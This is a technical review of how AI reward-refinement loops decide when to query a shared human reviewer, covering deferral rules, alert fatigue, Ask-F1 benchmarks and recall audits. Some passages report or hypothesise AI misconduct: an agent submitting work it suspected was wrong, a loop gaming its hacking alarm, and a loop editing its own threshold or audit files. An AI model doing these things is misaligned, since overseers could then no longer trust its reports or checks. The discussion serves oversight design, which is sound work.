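For task *i*, *C* is the number of periods until the task is finished, *N*^S is the number of searches and *N*^Q is the number of questions sent. *N*^H is the total number of answers. The weights are *w* for each period of delay, *c* for each search, *κ* for each question that interrupts the person and *η* for the time the person takes to answer.

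In a reward refinement loop, searching could mean retraining with another seed or calling a stronger judge. Each failed search makes it less likely that the next one will succeed. If the records contain the requirement with probability *p*, and a search finds it with probability *α* when it is there, the chance of success after *k* failures is

$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

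With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that the next search succeeds drops to 21% after one failure and 8% after three.

Suppose the agent has no other work, the manager is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and a period of delay and an answer each cost 1. The agent should ask at once if the interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three failed searches if it costs 8.

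An agent can keep searching after it asks. In the same example, it should do so whenever the manager is unavailable, until five searches have failed. A successful search saves the price of an answer and an average wait of two periods, which together are worth 3. A search that costs 0.1 is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can have more reason to ask. Suppose an agent's records have a 50% chance of containing the requirement, and one search is enough to find out. The interruption now costs 1, and the other costs are the same as before.

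If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search for the requirement first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager answers half the time. If it has one period of work left, it should ask immediately. If the manager is available, the agent gets the answer while doing work it had to do anyway. If not, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the requirement. The manager therefore answers 75% of the time.

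Withdrawal makes asking early worthwhile. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, searching first would be better, with an expected total cost of 3.60. With withdrawal, asking first lowers this to 3.55. That saves the agent only 1.4% but raises the number of answers the manager can expect to give by half, which could be a bad trade if other agents are waiting. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a loop uses its reviewer unless delays are also considered.

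### Why each loop can't compute its own priority

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own loop, such as its urgency, always puts the queue in the right order. In their counterexample, the person is always available and the tasks have no other work left. Task A is urgent, with a delay penalty of 4, and has a 75% chance of finding its own answer. Task B has a delay penalty of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay penalty of 0.5 and can't find its answer without the person. The table shows the expected total penalty for each choice of which task to help first.

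| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because delaying B does little harm. Once C joins the queue, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The person should instead answer B while A searches, since A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score computed from each task alone can't rank A first in one case and B first in the other.

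Calculating the best plan for all the tasks together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The pairwise coordination policy solves only the problems with one or two tasks and adds up the results:

$$\hat V=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}\big(V_{ij}-V_i-V_j\big)$$

*V*ᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task *i* if it has a person to itself, and *V*ᵢⱼ is the lowest expected cost of tasks *i* and *j* if they share one. The difference in brackets is the extra cost of sharing. Suppose two agents can only wait, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the expected cost. In every period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

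### How well the pairwise policy works

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the exact optimum on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks each. In the table, the "separate" policy uses the same kind of calculation but doesn't account for the effect of sharing the reviewer.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
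| Pairwise | 0.07% | – |
| Separate | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

Most of the improvement over the three simple rules comes from weighing search against asking, which the separate policy also does. Accounting for the fact that the loops share a reviewer adds little with three or four loops, but it matters more in larger groups. In simulations, the pairwise policy's saving over the separate one rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

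In a case study, language model agents handled purchasing tasks by reading documents to find the missing requirement and choosing a supplier. The researchers ran ten groups of four tasks in each of four settings. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, although it tied with two other policies when the person was always available and searches were expensive. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, its average cost was 11.2% lower than the separate policy's, and it asked 3.0 questions per group instead of 4.0. The saving varied widely between groups, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, but the average was close to the model's prediction of 9.4%.

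In this case study, a script that always returned the right answer stood in for the person. The theory also assumes that human answers are always correct, a successful search is always right, and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. A reward loop can't rely on these assumptions. A reviewer may miss a dangerous force on video, and retraining with another seed may produce a higher score from a policy with the same fault.

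The policy also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. Underestimating availability by 20 percentage points raised the average gap to 0.74% and the largest to about 10%, both larger than the separate policy's. A new loop has no records to base these estimates on, so a simpler rule may be safer at first.

### When answers arrive late

The purchasing agents can identify what they are missing, but a judge may not detect its own errors. The loop can learn how reliable the judge is only by sending cases to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a language model that answers questions and a queue of experts. The system finds out whether the model's answer was right only if it defers the question, and only once an expert reaches it.

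The best rule is to defer when the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence is below

$$\tau_t(b)=1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

where *b* is the number of questions already waiting and *c*ₑ is the loss from a wrong answer. *M* is the price of the review plus the expected future cost of making the queue longer. This is the basic deferral rule for a reviewer who is never wrong, with a price that rises as the queue grows.

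In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. For the last question of a run, the threshold is 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.44 with three questions waiting and 0.09 with seven. Earlier questions have the same or lower thresholds because they can also delay later ones.

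The system still has to estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level. If it relies on the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers can make a level look reliable. The system then stops deferring cases at that level and never gets the labels that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues instead use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as labels arrive. The system therefore defers more cases at first, though fewer when the queue is long.

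The researchers tested this on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using recorded answers from small Qwen models and a simulated expert. They measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On the medical questions, the two main models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A system that treated agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as a less cautious variant of the learning method. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide, such a system worked about as well as the researchers' standard method.

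In this model, experts are also always correct, and the accuracy at each confidence level never changes. In rubric training, the policy may change before a reviewer answers, so the label may describe behaviour the policy no longer produces. The loop should store the checkpoint with each question and give less weight to answers about older checkpoints.

### Limiting each reviewer's share

Some teams have several reviewers but can't send everything to the best one. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, fix the long-run share of cases that each person or model handles. They prove that the best rule gives case *x* to whoever has the highest value of

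$$\mu_a(x)-\lambda_a$$

where *μ*ₐ(*x*) is the expected accuracy of reviewer *a* on that case and *λ*ₐ is a "shadow price" for the reviewer's limited time. Suppose a senior reviewer has a price of 0.10 and a junior one 0.02. If they would be right 95% and 90% of the time, the junior reviewer gets the case, by 0.88 to 0.85. If the junior reviewer would be right only 70% of the time, the senior one gets it.

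The system can calculate each reviewer's penalty as cases arrive. It keeps a counter for each reviewer that rises when they receive more than their share of cases and falls when they receive less, and it subtracts a multiple of that counter from their expected accuracy. For someone with a 10% share, the counter rises by 0.9 with each case they take and falls by 0.1 with each case that goes elsewhere.

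In tests on images, text and tables, this produced fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Most of the "reviewers" were models, although one test used recorded answers from a person. Assigning cases in batches of 100 reduced errors a little further, because the system could compare cases before assigning them. Very large batches did worse because they delayed learning. The shares apply only over the long run, so a sudden burst of questions can still leave one loop waiting for hours.

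A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on how many cases they have already seen. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in the decision to defer. Its simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then tire, and only the cases sent to them add to their fatigue. After the warm-up, each deferral therefore lowers the expert's accuracy on later cases. The method beat earlier ones that assume constant accuracy, but no real experts took part in the test.

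### Interruptions and false alarms

The single penalty *κ* for an interruption simplifies a complicated effect. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reports that people often forget to return to the original task, and those who do return usually take longer and make more errors. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* describes an experiment in which people needed 485 to 639 extra milliseconds to resume, depending on which step the interruption came before. The differences between the best and worst moments were small to medium, at 0.41 to 0.52 standard deviations.

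People can partly adapt to interruptions. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* reports that more frequent interruptions made people faster and more accurate on the interrupted tasks but slower on the uninterrupted ones. These laboratory tasks last seconds or minutes, so the results can't supply a value of *κ* for an engineer who stops writing code to watch two clips, but they suggest that interruptions also cause some loss on the work done between questions.

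Frequent alerts also affect how people respond to each one. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

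The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to new reminders did not decline over time. Ancker and colleagues conclude that the problem is too many uninformative alerts. The study is observational, and rejecting a reminder is often the right decision, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. But the study is still a good reason to keep loops from repeating questions. If five loops all produce a humanoid that hops backwards, the reviewer should get one question about it, and the answer should go to all five.

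### Rare faults and misleading advice

False alarms also make real faults rarer among the cases a reviewer sees, and people miss rare targets more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they were constantly told there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies tended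 to report larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true average could be lower.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven fixes tried in an earlier study helped people find more rare targets. That fix added short bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback on them, but it also increased false alarms. A loop could do something similar by mixing clips with known faults into its audits.

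Showing the reviewer the judge's verdict can introduce a different error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
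|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are unusually large. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Participants in that study answered before seeing the feedback, which may have protected them, although the tasks and readers also differed. Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who could consult a chatbot with deliberately inserted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who had an error-free version.

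A loop should therefore collect the reviewer's verdict before showing the judge's. It can still show force readings and extra camera angles first, because they don't suggest an answer.

### How more alarms can catch fewer faults

The basic deferral rule treats the reviewer's error rate *e* as fixed, but the evidence on rare faults and fatigue suggests that *e* depends on the number and quality of the questions. In an invented example, a group of loops produces 100 policies, 10 of which have a serious fault. Each missed fault counts as a loss of 200 and each review as a loss of 5.

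| Trigger | Reviews | Faults sent to the reviewer | Share of those the reviewer catches | Faults missed in total | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 8 | 90% | 2.8 | 635 |
| Sensitive, if accuracy stays the same | 60 | 10 | 90% | 1.0 | 500 |
| Sensitive, if accuracy falls | 60 | 10 | 65% | 3.5 | 1,000 |

The sensitive trigger is better if the reviewer catches 90% of the faults sent by either trigger. But only one in six of the cases it sends has a fault, compared with about half for the strict trigger, and the reviewer may miss more faults when they are rarer. If the reviewer's catch rate with the sensitive trigger falls below about 83%, the strict trigger is better. At 65%, more faults go uncaught with the sensitive trigger than with the strict one, even though the sensitive trigger sends every fault to the reviewer.

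The queue also lowers the threshold below which a loop should ask. The earlier threshold was 0.85, with a mistake counted as a loss of 100. If each question also delays other loops, adding a loss of 10, the threshold drops to 0.75. If the reviewer's error rate also rises from 10% to 18%, the threshold drops to 0.67. A busy reviewer should therefore get fewer, more carefully chosen questions, even though some doubtful verdicts will go unchecked.

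Adding reviewers may be the best remedy, but who they are matters too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, discusses whether people who supervise AI should do so full-time or also serve customers themselves. Full-time supervisors may notice trouble earlier and step in faster, but they mostly see conversations that have gone wrong and may lose their other skills. Staff with both jobs may step in later, but they got better results on the cases that the AI couldn't handle. A full-time reviewer of reward loops would likewise see mostly suspected failures and could forget what a normal policy looks like.

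### What to do while waiting

While a loop waits for the reviewer, it can keep doing work that will be useful whatever the reviewer decides, or that might make the question unnecessary. It should postpone steps that are hard to undo. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can answer before the action becomes irreversible. The table applies these ideas to reward refinement. Every entry is an inference, because no study has tested a shared reviewer with reward loops.

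| Step | While the question waits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new seeds, or training a short probe for longer | Continue | The fault may disappear, and the loop can then withdraw the question |
| Recording better video and sensor readings | Continue | The reviewer will need less time and make fewer mistakes |
| Writing a reward for each possible answer | Continue | This takes little compute, and one of them will be ready when the answer arrives |
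| Training on a rubric that may have a loophole | Save a checkpoint, then continue for a limited number of steps | The loop can go back, but an exploit may spread and waste the extra training |
| Starting a long training run that depends on the answer | Hold, unless waiting would cost more than the run | A wrong guess wastes the whole run |
| Deleting rival policies or old checkpoints | Hold | The reviewer may prefer one of them |
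| Releasing the final policy | Hold, and treat silence as a refusal | The harm may be impossible to undo |

The loop should withdraw a question only when the new evidence bears directly on it. A successful run with another seed may explain why one policy failed to press the button, but a question about whether a gait is acceptable should stay in the queue.

People also tend to answer several questions in one session, which the pairwise policy doesn't model. Wang and colleagues suggest having questions ready when a session starts. Before then, a shared queue could merge duplicates and drop questions that the loops have since resolved. It should also put the highest-stakes decisions near the beginning, before the reviewer gets tired.

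## Testing whether the loop asks when it should

A short queue is a good sign only if the loops' triggers still catch the faults that matter. To find out, a team has to measure both needless questions, which take up the reviewer's time, and missed questions, where the loop continues even though it needed a person.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts an AI agent's decisions about asking for help into four outcomes. For a reward loop, they are as follows.

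| | A person was needed | No person was needed |
|---|---|---|
| The loop asks | Useful question | Needless question |
| The loop continues | Missed question | Correct silence |

Precision is the share of the loop's questions that were useful, and recall is the share of cases needing a person in which the loop asked. Either is easy to maximise alone, since a loop can reach 100% recall by asking about every policy, or 100% precision by asking only once, about an obvious failure.

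The number of questions is not a good measure either. *CLEAT* (2026) compares methods for training agents to ask about vague instructions. Agents trained with different methods could ask at similar rates but differ substantially in how well they judged when asking was necessary.

HiL-Bench, which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, introduced in April 2026, combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one score:

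$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the paper's example, an agent asks fifty questions and finds four of the five gaps in a task's instructions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

However, Ask-F1 treats the two errors as equally serious, and in a reward loop they seldom are. Suppose 10 of 100 policies have a serious fault. Trigger A sends the reviewer 20 policies, 8 of them faulty, and trigger B sends 5, of which 4 are faulty. A has 40% precision and 80% recall, B has 80% precision and 40% recall, and both have an Ask-F1 of 53%. Suppose also that a missed fault counts as a loss of 200, a review counts as a loss of 5, and the reviewer catches every fault sent. The total loss is then 500 with A and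 1,225 with B. B is better only if the loss from a missed fault is less than about 19. A team should therefore report precision and recall separately and calculate the loss from its own figures.

### A benchmark with planted gaps

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Trinh and colleagues started with tasks that leading models could usually solve, then had experts plant three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick".

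The agent can send questions to a simulated human. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of these gaps, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant. In a sample of questions labelled by people, the simulated human recognised 91% of the relevant ones, so it sometimes rejects a good question.

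Agents seldom succeed by guessing, because the researchers kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. This suggests that if a reward loop asked questions only before training, it would miss many ambiguities that show up later in the rollouts.

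The table gives the April 2026 results for the four models in the original experiments. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

These models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given the missing information in advance. Otherwise, they lost most of that performance because they missed some of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one or two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four gaps.

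Agents did not always ask for help when they recognised a problem. Trinh and colleagues had another AI model classify the failed attempts. In 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks, Claude had pursued the wrong goal, made something up or submitted work it had reason to think was wrong. It did the last of these in eight of the 20, even though it could have asked for help.

### Scores in December 2026

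Newer models do much better. On the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 79.7 in December 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The top two scores have margins of error of about 4 points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

These figures are comparable only with one another, because Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the April table and 38.3 on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's main figure is unlabeled, but it is probably the share of tasks solved, since GPT-5.4's 9.7 is close to the 9% of tasks it solved in the April table and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%.

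If so, the leading models now find all the gaps in most tasks at least once in three attempts, because a task is almost impossible to solve without finding them. But the ranking doesn't measure how many needless questions the models ask. Developers could also have trained on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public.

*iPrefBench* (October 2026) also suggests that the problem remains. It tests agents that operate a phone for a user whose history they can read. The best agent asked about only 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. With a separate phase for asking questions, agents asked about more of these details and completed more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary.

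*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) examined 609 questions from agents that operate a computer. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 23% had nothing to do with any requirement, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. A reward loop could avoid many questions of this last kind by searching the task description and earlier answers before asking the reviewer.

### Training a model to ask

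Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They rewarded it with 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they added the share of gaps it had found. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks from each field.

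Precision and recall improved in both fields. The trained models also solved more tasks, although the reward gave no credit for solving them. Training on database tasks helped with software tasks and vice versa, which suggests that the models learned something more general than which database columns tend to be unclear.

This reward encourages asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for coverage, so asking again raises the expected reward if the chance of finding one is above about 15%. That threshold may be right for a model that rarely asks, but a loop with a busy reviewer would need a larger penalty for useless questions.

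### What these tasks show about reward design

The evidence applies most directly to incomplete instructions. The instruction for the Ant to "lie down" left out a fact that the user knew and could state in a sentence, which is the kind of gap found in HiL-Bench. But the humanoid that leaned on its package had a clear instruction and a perfect success rate, so a model that is good at finding gaps in instructions might still have accepted the policy.

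The human in HiL-Bench is also always right and always available. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Attempts that received such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other attempts in which the agent asked questions. A reviewer who misremembers the requirements could do similar damage to a reward. Every HiL-Bench task also contains several gaps, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent avoids asking questions when nothing is missing.

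*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used 2,483 requests from shopping conversations. About two-thirds were clear enough to need no question, and the rest were ambiguous. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It would have scored higher by never asking. Many of its questions were offers to add something to the shopping cart.

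A similar test for reward loops could start with robot tasks whose intended behaviour is fully known. Researchers would remove a requirement from half of the descriptions and leave the rest complete, then record when each loop asked and whether the answer improved the final policy. They could add tasks where the ranking score has a known flaw, such as a score that rewards a humanoid for hopping backwards, to test how the loops handle faults unrelated to the instructions.

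### How often Claude Code asks

Benchmarks show how agents behave when researchers have planted something to ask about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how often Claude Code asks in everyday use, and part of the analysis uses 500,000 sessions. Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to figures that Cosmic, a software company, quotes from the analysis. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

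People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

These rates do not measure precision or recall. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and some of those choices may not have needed a person. When users interrupted Claude, 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude probably should have asked about some of these first, but the data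 do not include faults that neither Claude nor the user noticed.

A drop in interventions therefore doesn't prove that a team's loops need less help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Success on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes the drop more reassuring, but Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded.

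### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

A team that reviews only flagged cases can measure its trigger's precision but not its recall. Suppose a trigger flags 40 of 200 reward revisions, and the reviewer finds faults in 24 of those 40. Precision is 60%, but recall is unknown because the other 160 revisions, which no one reviewed, might contain no faults or a hundred.

To estimate recall, the team has to audit a random sample of the other 160 revisions. Suppose it audits 32 and finds 2 faults. Because it audited one in five, each audited revision represents five.

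| Revisions | Number | Reviewed | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 32 | 2 | 10 |

The trigger caught 24 of an estimated 34 faults, a recall of about 71%. But this estimate is based on finding only two missed faults. An exact 95% interval for the number of missed faults runs from 2 to 30, which puts recall between 44% and 92%. If the team instead audited 80 revisions and found 5 faults, the estimated recall would be the same, but its interval would narrow to between 57% and 83%.

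The audit takes 16 reviews to find each fault, while the trigger takes fewer than two. But without the audit, the team wouldn't know that the trigger may be missing almost a third of the faults.

An audit that finds nothing also leaves some uncertainty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is greater than 30. The rule comes from finding the rate *p* at which *n* clean cases in a row would have only a 5% chance:

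$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the 32 audits had found no faults, up to about 15 of the 160 unflagged revisions (9%) could still be faulty. Showing that the fault rate is below 1% would take about 300 audits with no faults.

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses the same share of faults in flagged and unflagged revisions, the estimate of recall stays the same. But people miss more faults when faults are rare, as they are among unflagged revisions. If the reviewer catches 90% of the faults in flagged revisions and 65% in unflagged ones, there are about 27 faults in the flagged group and 15 in the unflagged group, and recall falls to 63%. Mixing audited cases with flagged ones, without telling the reviewer which are which, should reduce the difference in how many faults the reviewer misses.

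Most teams will also need to combine results from many loops, because a five-round search revises its reward only four times and 200 revisions would take 50 searches. The combined recall may then hide a loop whose trigger works badly.

A team can also audit some cases more often than others, for example half of the final policies but only a tenth of the early revisions. In the estimate, each fault found in a final policy would then count as two, and each fault found in an early revision as ten. Software should randomly select the cases to audit after the loop has decided whether to ask, because if the selection were available to the loop earlier, it could handle those cases differently.

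### What happens when asking is penalised

Since every question takes up a person's time, it seems natural to penalise the loop for asking. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters to take such a penalty into account. It answered ambiguous factual questions and tried to maximise

$$\text{accuracy}-\alpha\,(\text{questions})-\beta\,(\text{words in the answer})$$

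Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt includes the two penalties, *α* and *β*, so users can change them without retraining the model. When *α* rose from 0 to 2 to 20, the share of conversations with a question fell from 54.8% to 42.7% to 18.3%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model without this training, asked more often as the stated penalty rose, from 23.6% of conversations with no penalty to 49.6% at the highest penalty. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will ask less because its prompt describes the reviewer's time as valuable.

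The trained model's overall rate of asking responded sensibly to the penalty, but its individual decisions were much less reliable. Berant and colleagues found that when raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed the best choice about asking, the model made the correct change in only 45% of cases.

A penalty for asking is useful only if the rest of the score reflects the harm done when the loop fails to ask. Berant and colleagues know the correct answers, so they can measure accuracy, and in their setting asking is worthwhile when it is expected to raise accuracy by more than *α*. A reward loop usually has only its proxy reward or its judge. The humanoid leaning on its package already had a perfect success rate, so an answer from the user couldn't have raised it. A loop trained on that success rate minus a penalty for questions would learn never to ask about the posture, however small the penalty.

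A model can stop asking even without an explicit penalty. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous. One bonus rewarded useful questions, measured by how much the user's reply raised the probability a frozen copy of the model gave to the correct answer. A second bonus added 0.3 when the model asked about an ambiguous case, and subtracted 0.3 when it didn't ask about one or asked about a clear case. The table shows the effect of removing or changing these bonuses.

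| Training | Asks when the case is ambiguous | Asks when the case is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Both bonuses | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No bonus for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No bonus for useful questions | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither bonus | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Both bonuses, but the model in training scores its own questions | 23.3% | 9.8% |

With only a reward for correct answers, the model asked in fewer than one in ten ambiguous cases. It also asked much less when the frozen copy no longer scored its questions, probably because the scoring changed as the model did. Each version had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. The bonus for when to ask requires someone to label cases as ambiguous or clear. In a reward loop, audits could supply those labels, as long as the team keeps some audited cases out of training to measure recall.

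A loop can also learn to avoid its trigger without fixing the fault. In the earlier grid-world example, an agent could set off the hacking alarm by walking in circles and collecting a small bonus for each step. If the language model halved every bonus, the same agent would take about twice as many steps to set off the alarm but would be no better at reaching the goal. A search that favours rewards with few alarms could select this change by accident.

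If a team does penalise questions, it should also penalise the faults that audits find, heavily enough to make up for those that audits miss. Suppose each question counts as a loss of 5, each missed fault counts as a loss of 200, and audits check one in five unflagged cases. If the penalty for each fault found is 200, the expected penalty for an unflagged fault is only 40, so the loop will ask only when the probability of a fault is above 12.5%. If the penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty equals the real loss of 200, and the loop will ask whenever the probability is above 2.5%.

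### Who should control the trigger

The language model that writes the rewards could decide when to call a person, or separate software could apply a rule. Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared versions of both in a game where an assistant has to identify which object a shopper means. A correct answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. When two objects remain, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly scores 0.9.

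The researchers first trained a model to imitate an ideal questioner, then continued the training in several ways. With GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the same model both decided whether to ask and wrote the question. With their own method, BACE, the model stayed fixed and wrote both a possible question and a possible answer, and a small added component chose between them. The table shows how often each method asked the ideal number of questions, up to a limit of three, and then answered correctly. It covers cases where the ideal questioner needed two questions, or three or more.

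| Method | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO, one model decides and writes | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| BACE, separate component decides | 85.3% | 56.2% |

In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations, even though second questions were well worth asking. Keeping the decision separate prevented further training from weakening the tendency to ask. More than 99% of BACE's decisions also followed a rule that a designer could write in one line of code, which was to ask while more than one object remained possible.

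Reward loops rarely have a complete list of possible meanings, so no rule will work as well there. An outside rule can act only on what it measures. It could compare scores from two judges or check whether a policy is about to be released, but it wouldn't detect that "lie down" has two meanings. A language model might, but it may also detect a problem and carry on anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, and its behaviour can change with the next version.

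It is therefore most sensible to let either the software or the model call the reviewer. Fixed software should apply the thresholds, choose the audits and require approval for actions that are hard to undo. The model should be free to add questions but not to cancel the software's. Anthropic similarly describes its own agents' ability to stop and ask as a complement to permission systems and human oversight.

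This protection works only if the model can't edit the software. A loop that rewrites its own reward code may have access to the file that sets the threshold or to the log the audits draw from. The team should store both where the loop can't change them, and a person should approve any new threshold.
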